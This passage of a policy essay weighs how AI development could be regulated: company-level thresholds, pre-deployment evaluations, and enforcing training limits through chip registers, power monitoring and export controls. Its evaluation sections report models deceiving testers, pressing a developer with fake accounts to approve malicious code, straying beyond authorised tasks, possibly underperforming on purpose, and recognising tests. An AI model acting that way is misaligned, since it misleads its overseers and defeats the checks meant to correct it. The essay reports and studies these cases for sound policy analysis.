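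It would also remove the need to decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model, as lawyers must under a rule about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk. This would largely close the gap Kwon and Casper found for internal models that change every day.

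Beyond that, the proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. A light version would require disclosure. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and constant inspection. The two writers say they may disagree about how far to go.

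A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

Small developers are a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-level thresholds, citing DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company whose models had worldwide influence. They add that a threshold based on head count would miss some leading AI companies, while one based on total size would include huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would address the last two objections but could still miss a company like DeepSeek. If a frontier training run costs 500 million dollars today and efficiency triples each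 year, matching the result in two years would cost about 56 million dollars, even if chips got no cheaper. A company could spend that much every year and stay far below the billion-dollar trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules would not be enough if very dangerous abilities spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict controls on owning such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience.

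A regulator that knows a company spends a billion dollars knows whom to watch, but not which of the company's training runs to stop. That is enough for disclosure, security and inspection. A licence or a cap would still need some test for the model itself, and regulators would again face all the difficulties of choosing one. The FRONTIER Act pairs company size with a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk, while California combines company revenue with training compute. These mixtures look more practical than either approach alone, though California's still has the weaknesses of the compute threshold.

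### Which errors rules on use share

Rules on use can also cover too much or too little. Texas's HB 1709 might have caught ordinary job advertisements, while New York City's hiring law shows how easily the intended targets can escape. An employer can avoid a rule on automated decisions by having somebody approve each one without reading it. Rules on use also become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any law about the proper way to use a technology builds in today's assumptions about how people should work, and so may forbid better ways that nobody has thought of yet.

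Regulators of AI use have better evidence than regulators of AI development. They can examine a rejected tenant's application or a misdiagnosed patient's records and revise the rule accordingly. Their mistakes are also easier to contain, because a bad rule on hiring software affects only hiring. But rules that cover only released products don't address accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

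The one difficulty unique to development rules is that regulators must decide whom to cover before there is a model to examine, and this matters more the stronger the rule is. A developer wrongly covered by a crude threshold loses some staff time if it only has to report its plans, but may lose its business if it has to wait for a licence. A threshold as rough as training compute is therefore good enough for reporting duties, provided that officials keep revising it. A cap or a training licence needs a much more accurate test, and nobody has yet found one that works before training begins.

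## Whether pre-deployment evaluations can support development controls

Tests for dangerous abilities should measure a model's risk more accurately than a count of the operations used to train it. But while a company can hold back its own model because a test result worries it, a regulator who blocks one has to defend the result against the company's lawyers, perhaps in court.

To support a development control, an evaluation needs a legal definition of unacceptable danger, and a second team repeating the test should get roughly the same result. The test should rarely flag a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. The testers shouldn't depend on the developer for their income or for permission to publish. The result also has to arrive while officials can still prevent harm.

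Simpler AI systems come fairly close to this standard. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of software with a single task, such as screening tenants, can hold back some past cases from training and compare the software's predictions with what happened. Another evaluator with the same data can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task, and changing its instructions or fine-tuning it a little can alter its behaviour considerably. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to judge whether a model could cause or enable critical harm without knowing how people would use it. Their objection is persuasive for harms that depend on users, but weaker when the question is whether a model can do one specific dangerous thing unaided, because testers can instruct it to try.

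### A hacking test with a clear answer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' ability to hack into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026). Experts spent five months building the network with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). They followed good security practice and deliberately left no way in, so a model had to find its own.

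GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's control, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Its median run cost $168.

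These results come close to what a legal test would need. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity already defines the danger, and AISI thought the results supported that rating for both Astra models. The results were also consistent, with 12 successes in 12 runs. That implies, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent on this network. The older model's failures suggest that the network wasn't easy.

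But a setup error by AISI gave the models more initial access than intended. No defenders were watching the network, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

How much these limits matter depends on the rule. If a government is deciding how well a company must guard a model's parameters, it is right to test the model with its safeguards off, because a thief could remove them. For a decision about release, officials also need to know how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got through. The setup error matters under either rule, and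 a company challenging a regulator's decision would certainly bring it up. AISI would need to rerun the test without the error to find out how much it had helped.

A test this hard to build can also go out of date quickly. Shanklin's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The test can still separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, but it can't show whether the next model is better than Astra. ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100 percent, has the same problem. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A test named in a statute would soon measure very little, so legislators would do better to define the ability and let an agency replace the tests.

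### Why failing a test proves less

A model that breaks into a network in an evaluation has shown that it can, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools, unhelpful instructions or too little time.

In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had perfect average scores on individual exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws. On exercises in evading detection, it scored only 52 percent, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the model got into a hardened network in every run it completed. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the targets were different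 and AISI had given the model extra access. Still, an official who had read only Irregular's assessment might have believed for three months that hardened networks were safe from the model.

Repeating a failed test helps, though less than one might expect. If a model fails all of n independent runs, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

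After 12 failures, the model might still succeed 22 percent of the time. Even a 1 percent success rate would be useful to an attacker who can afford a hundred attempts. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failed runs, which would cost around half a million dollars at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A government could afford that, but the result would apply only to that network and that set of tools, and someone might fine-tune the model the next week. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the European think tank CFG cites research in which removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning cost as little as 200 dollars, and findings from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that extra tools can bring out dangerous abilities.

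In June 2026 the evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread instructions and showed poor research judgement during the tests, and partly because of information that Anthropic supplied. Expert judgement of this kind is sensible, but it would be hard to write into law as a pass mark.

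Error rates matter even for a good test. Suppose a regulator examines 20 models, of which two are dangerous, with a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. On average, the test will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, so about half its alarms will be false. It will have about a one-in-five chance of missing at least one of the dangerous models. A false alarm could ruin a company if it leads to a ban, but is only a nuisance if it leads to another week of testing. Nobody knows the real error rates for frontier models, because measuring them would require knowing independently which models are dangerous.

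### Testing what a model is inclined to do

Testing for misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, is even harder than testing for abilities. One successful attack is enough to demonstrate an ability, but to show that a model can be trusted, testers would need to know how it behaves in situations they can't safely create, such as a real opportunity to escape the company's control.

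Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed risk through a long argument instead of a single test. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company listed several ways it might be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

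In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought much less of its evidence. They judged that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

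METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the safety argument weakens with each more capable model, even if that model is trained just as carefully. The review is also limited because METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its own work as relatively lightweight. More access might have made METR's view more or less favourable.

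Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra argued that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for an auditor to verify or disprove, and that investigators should therefore concentrate on producing more evidence.

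Models' awareness of being tested makes evidence from pre-deployment evaluations harder to interpret. Anthropic looks for signs of this awareness using interpretability tools, which partly reveal what a model is representing as it works. A judge model then scores each test transcript on whether the awareness affected a substantive choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the judge found such an effect in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did.

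A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

In the AISI test that affected real people, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated, but the two organisations disagreed about whether improved training or awareness of the test explained it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because only better training would be a reason to relax a restriction.

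### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Weak tests can still stop a model when they produce a bad result. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

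This is evidence that evaluations can affect decisions worth a lot of money. OpenAI had seen enough bad behaviour from GPT-6.1 Astra to prefer to wait, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It didn't have to prove that GPT-6.1 Astra would cause a disaster, or even that its tests were especially accurate.

A regulator could reasonably act on similar evidence, but it would have to publish a standard and apply it to every company. Its predecessor's failure also doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe. The tests may have become easier to pass because OpenAI fixed the underlying fault, or because it trained the model in a way that hid the fault.

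### Who does the testing, and on what terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's work for Anthropic shows that independence is also affected by other factors, such as who supplies the information and who controls publication. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) took no payment and had ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also have blocked publication of the misalignment review in October or removed any part of the review. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions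 stayed the same.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that the team has six members, company hardware and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. But METR's November report on AI-assisted research was heavily redacted. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and readers would especially want to see evidence of that kind.

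Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security) whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR's record partly addresses this doubt. It has published criticism of Anthropic, including a finding in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But METR works there with Anthropic's permission. A company that disliked such reviews could invite a friendlier evaluator, or none at all if it had something serious to hide.

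A law could fix much of this without making companies publish their secrets. It could give approved evaluators a right of access, stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, and let the regulator read the full evidence while the public gets an edited version. Cotra's case for publishing as much as possible would still apply, because scientists outside the companies can judge an evaluator only if they can see how it reached its conclusions.

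Government testers aren't automatically independent either. Under President Trump's June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have staff with security clearances and don't rely on AI companies for money. But they rely on the government, so they would be better protected against pressure from a developer than from an administration that wanted a particular result.

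Independent testers are not necessarily competent. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed this year happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and AISI has had both its setup error and the Mythos 5 incident. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, which is a sensible precaution but may make the tests less realistic and easier for a model to recognise. A law that relied on outside testers would therefore need to set standards for them too, starting with containment.

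### What tests can tell a regulator before and during training

Before training starts, there is no model to test, so a regulator can only forecast from earlier models and the developer's plans. Forecasts of general progress can be useful. METR, for example, thought the results for Mythos 5 were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Specific abilities are harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy test, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, succeeded in every run it completed. If AISI couldn't foresee that change, a licensing board would probably struggle to predict the abilities of a model that hasn't been trained yet. Anthropic also warns in its risk report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

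During training, testers can examine snapshots, which are copies of the unfinished model. OpenAI's August tests of Astra came early enough for the company to restrict some of its work weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. A regulator with the same information could have required the same precautions. METR also had an early look at Mythos 5.2. Its observations, dated 23 September, describe a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but they were not published until 9 November, nearly seven weeks later (METR, 2026).

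A bad result from a snapshot is useful immediately, because a model that can already hack a hardened network needs better protection that day. A good result is much less informative, since the developer may add the missing ability in the next round of reinforcement learning. Regulators could require tests at set points, such as every time training compute doubles, but post-training can greatly change a model's behaviour with comparatively little compute. Regulators would also need tests that take hours or days, because ten business days is too slow if the model changes every night.

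The best time for a compulsory check may be just before a company starts using a model internally. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Requiring such evaluations by law would close part of the gap that release tests leave, though officials would have to decide which internal changes require a new evaluation. Assessments could also take place at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, whether or not those companies released anything.

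CFG argued that pre-deployment evaluations come too late for the most dangerous systems, which someone could steal before release. It wanted governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require guarantees of safety before development begins. But no evaluation could provide such a guarantee, so a government that required one would in practice ban those systems and would need to justify the ban in some other way.

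### Which controls the evidence could support

| Control | What an evaluation would have to show | Whether current evaluations could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection for a model's parameters | The model has a dangerous ability when its safeguards are off | Yes for hacking, if testers have access early enough |
| Conditions on release, such as limiting access to approved customers | The model has the ability, and its safeguards don't contain it well enough | Mostly for hacking, with new tests after each major change |
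| Limits on internal use | The model is dangerous or behaves badly in realistic tests | Bad results could justify limits, but good results couldn't rule out the need for them |
| A temporary halt to a training run | A snapshot has reached a defined danger level | Sometimes, for abilities with clear tests |
| A certificate that a model is safe | The model lacks dangerous abilities and tendencies in all relevant settings | No |
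| Permission to begin training | A model that does not exist yet will be safe enough | No |

The effect of the stronger controls depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Tests for misalignment are so poor that officials will often fail if they must prove a model is misaligned before restricting it. If the developer must prove that it isn't, no frontier developer could currently pass. Legislators could avoid both outcomes by attaching specific duties to abilities that testers can demonstrate. For example, a model that can break into hardened networks would require tight security and restricted access, even while experts still disagreed about what it was inclined to do.

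## Whether limits on training can be enforced at home and abroad

A limit on training works only if somebody can tell when a company or government breaks it. Koonin thinks nobody could do this internationally, because AI offers "no facility to inspect at the international level". Readers can check much of that claim with simple arithmetic, since a training run of a given size needs a fairly predictable number of chips and amount of electricity.

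### How big a training run is

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the H100's peak speed. In 100 days it will do about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations. A run at California's threshold would therefore need:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the run will draw about 40 megawatts. A developer willing to take a year could use about 8,000 chips.

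Colossus 2 in Tennessee is probably the largest data centre now operating. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put it at 1,246 megawatts on 27 November, with computing power equal to 1,475,000 H100s. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take if it used the whole site at the same efficiency.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
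|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's proposed cap) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | 20 days |

Koonin is right about the first row, because a few hundred chips fit in a large room and nobody outside could tell what they were doing. The claim fails for the last row, because a run drawing 400 megawatts, about half the average electricity use of San Diego, would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, on current trends, the largest runs could grow to use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s each within two years.

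A training run well above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could take place at a site missing from the best public list. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly covers sites planned for at least about 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A 100-megawatt site could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so reaching the threshold in that time would take about 40 megawatts. Newer chips would reduce this to about 25 megawatts, since Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing.

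### What outsiders can see

Researchers can learn a lot about a large site without its owner's help. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public documents to study a campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They excluded one zone that had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that other buildings were running. They estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment, and that the three in operation held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

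There was much more uncertainty about the chips than about the buildings. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval ran from 36,000 to 141,000. On 6 November Epoch almost halved its estimate of the computing power at another Huawei site, in Wuhu, but hardly changed its estimate of the power supply. Three weeks later it raised its figure for Colossus 2 by a third. National totals are no easier to estimate. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed 15-fold.

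The world's largest AI data centres, about 60 sites including some still under construction, account for only roughly 27 percent of its AI computing power, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Satellite images can direct inspectors to a site, but they can't show who is using it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists four users of that one site, including Anthropic. Enforcing a limit on training would therefore take more than satellite images.

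### From counting chips to checking their work

A regulator would start by finding out where the chips are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording each sale or move in a register, and auditing chips at random. Random audits require few checks if a large share of the chips is missing. If 1 percent of the chips at a site are gone, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. But 290 chips missing from a site the size of Colossus 2 would be only 0.02 percent, and an auditor would need to check about 15,000 for the same chance.

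Companies can also rent chips, so cloud providers would have to identify large customers and report very large jobs. A customer might divide a training run among several providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an argument that regulators could still detect this if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

Inspectors would then visit the data centres. Belfield describes a way to check whether chips are busy without learning what they are computing. The auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return the solution in time may be running undeclared work. Inspectors could also compare the equipment with the register and look for tampering.

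The hardest step is determining whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one (inference), because a cap on training would usually permit inference. Researchers have made progress on this in 2026, though mostly in the laboratory or in simulations.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from a datacentre's electricity use. In a large training run, the chips all calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference lacks. Using a meter outside the operator's control, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day they still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs.

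In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If that held for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the operator would need 56,000 to 106,000 chips and roughly 80 to 150 megawatts, which would make the site easier to spot from above. However, all of the power data came from a computer model, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The method might also do worse on reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers.

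Rahman and Tajdari instead used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use, which don't reveal the model or its data. They ran 1,404 tests on nine kinds of chip and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. On the hardest disguised cases, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent, and the lower figure is worse than chance. They detected nearly all training spread across several chips, but their largest machines had only eight. The method also depends on the chip's owner being unable to falsify the readings, which would require secure hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into the chip, so it doesn't rely on the chip's own readings. Its tests used a real Nvidia chip and included training hidden inside declared inference.

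| Means of enforcement | Status in December 2026 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced chips | Proposed; export licences cover some sales | Misses chips sold earlier, or made in secret |
| Reporting by cloud providers | Partial, through export rules | Customers hide who they are; companies with their own chips have no provider to report them |
| Inspection of data centres | Proposed | Inspectors see only the sites they know about |
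| Power meters and chip readings | Prototypes | Disguised training, false alarms, tampering |
| Secure devices attached to chips | Early development | They reveal nothing about chips without them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Available now | Loyal or frightened staff keep quiet |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining technical checks with evidence from staff, so that no single method has to work perfectly and someone hiding a training run would have to defeat several at once. They think governments could eventually become confident about uses that involve thousands of chips over several months, but that determined states could get round the technical checks until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that the more effective tools would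 take at least two years to develop. It also warned that improvements in distributed training, which links chips in different places, might make it unsafe to exempt sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

Secure devices would leave a further gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking that every publicly available model came from a verified training run. This would catch a company that tried to sell a model trained in secret, but not a government that kept one for military use.

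Limits on training are much easier to enforce at home than abroad, because American officials can question a company's staff and punish lies. They could probably enforce a limit on training runs above 10²⁶ operations now, without new sensors. A domestic limit of 10²⁴ would be harder to enforce, because far more businesses and universities could afford enough chips to exceed it.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

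Nuclear inspection works largely by tracking material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits declared sites and compares what it finds with the records. AI should be easier to monitor in one way, because fewer companies make the essential equipment. Belfield counted between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear-exporting countries jointly control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain.

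Nuclear inspectors have other advantages. Enriching uranium takes specialised machinery, but the same chip can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, so AI inspectors have to check how chips are used as well as who has them. The computation needed for a given AI ability may also shrink threefold a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. And once training ends, the product is a file that someone can copy. Koonin acknowledges that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded nuclear inspection for a time. Inspection was still useful despite those failures, and a limit on AI training could also be useful despite some evasion, if the evaders had to work slowly and on a small scale.

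Koonin ranks biological weapons as harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear weapons but easier than AI. A biological programme can fit in an ordinary laboratory, but it may leave traces, such as large trials or the vaccination of a country's own population. Small training runs are similarly easy to hide and may leave even fewer traces. Cloud companies could screen customers much as DNA suppliers screen orders, but this would miss anyone who already owned a few hundred chips. The largest runs are easier to detect, as nuclear programmes are, at least until they finish.

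Chemical weapons may be a more useful precedent than either. Belfield points out that an international organisation already rigorously inspects chemical plants, most of which make ordinary products. Data centres are also mostly private and harmless, and their owners would similarly worry about trade secrets.

### Chips and the race with China

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. China is much further behind in computing power. Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has about 5 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch's latest figures. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and thought that export controls would make it hard to catch up. China's main advantage is electricity. In *In the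 AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) report that the enormous amount of power capacity China is building could help narrow the gap.

Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

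The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said it was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other places. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

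The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can use about 760 of them at one site, or at several linked sites, before the rule applies. In 100 days those chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold but more than twice MIRI's proposed cap.

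Commerce had loosened a related policy ten months earlier. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen remote users, and an independent laboratory had to examine every shipment. A government that can impose those conditions on exports could probably run a chip register.

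Smuggling is harder to assess. Koonin notes that traders have long evaded export controls by sending goods through third countries. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with Commerce citing the risk of diversion. Officials evidently take the problem seriously, but that isn't evidence of how many chips have been smuggled. Smugglers would have to move 29,000 H100s to equip a single 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rented capacity was more than 30 times that, so remote access has probably mattered more than smuggling for training large models.

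The same rule formally removed the Biden-era control on exporting model weights, which was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). American policy therefore now restricts the hardware used to train AI models more systematically than the models themselves.

### How long one country's limits would last

Whether an American limit slowed AI development worldwide would depend on where legislators set it. With the efficiency assumed earlier, the chips at Horinger could do 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, so a cap at that level would restrain American companies while at least one Chinese site could soon exceed it. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the same chips about a year. A higher cap, combined with effective controls on chips, would therefore leave the United States less exposed. Both times are probably too short, because Huawei's software may use its chips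 less efficiently than assumed.

Suppose American developers halted completely when Chinese developers were six months behind. Without American models to learn from or enough chips, the Chinese developers might advance at half the earlier American pace and take a year to reach the point where the Americans stopped. After two years, the world's best model would be six months' normal progress beyond that point instead of two years', so the halt would have delayed the frontier by 18 months. If the Chinese developers kept up the full American pace, the delay would be only six months. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how one country's halt could slow the world's progress for a while and also give up that country's lead.

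*Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter from Navigating AI Risks, argued that the United States was far enough ahead of China to adopt safety rules even if they slowed innovation. That argument is weaker now that Chinese models are only months behind, although the US lead in chips is still large.

China might also restrain itself. It was restricting its own technology companies before 2023, and Belfield noted in 2024 that a Communist Party plenum document had committed the country to setting up an AI safety body. But by 2025, Baker and colleagues thought the government had retreated from stricter proposals, as some in China argued that failing to develop was itself the greatest threat to security. They saw a similar retreat in Washington, but pointed out that rivals can change course quickly after a severe shock, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

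### Whether a laboratory could leave

Publishing a model is the easiest of the escapes from supervision that Koonin warned about, and no government could reverse it. Moving abroad is much harder for a company at the frontier. It can send its model's parameters across a border in seconds, but it would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, investors willing to pay for them, and staff willing to move their families. It may not even own the chips it uses now. Anthropic, for example, is one of the users of Colossus 2, but SpaceXAI owns the chips there.

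Companies could avoid a training limit at home by training abroad. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, began operating around the start of December with the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in about 11 days. But American export law still applies to American chips abroad. The November rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even by someone who took no part in the original sale. It also exempts many deliveries to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries, and a laboratory that moved its headquarters out of the United States could lose that exemption. The US government could refuse to license the chips if it wanted to stop a company from leaving to avoid a training limit.

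The threat to move abroad is more credible for future data centres than for existing ones. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so where a company chooses to build now will determine where most of its capacity is in a year or two. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that North America had 80 percent of the power planned in the giant data centre proposals of 2025. A training ban could quickly reduce that share, but a reporting duty almost certainly wouldn't.

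A smaller country has less power to keep its laboratories from leaving. If Britain alone capped training, a British company could continue on chips rented in Texas, which British law wouldn't cover. It would also have to leave fewer chips behind than a company leaving a larger country.

### Acting alone, with allies or with China

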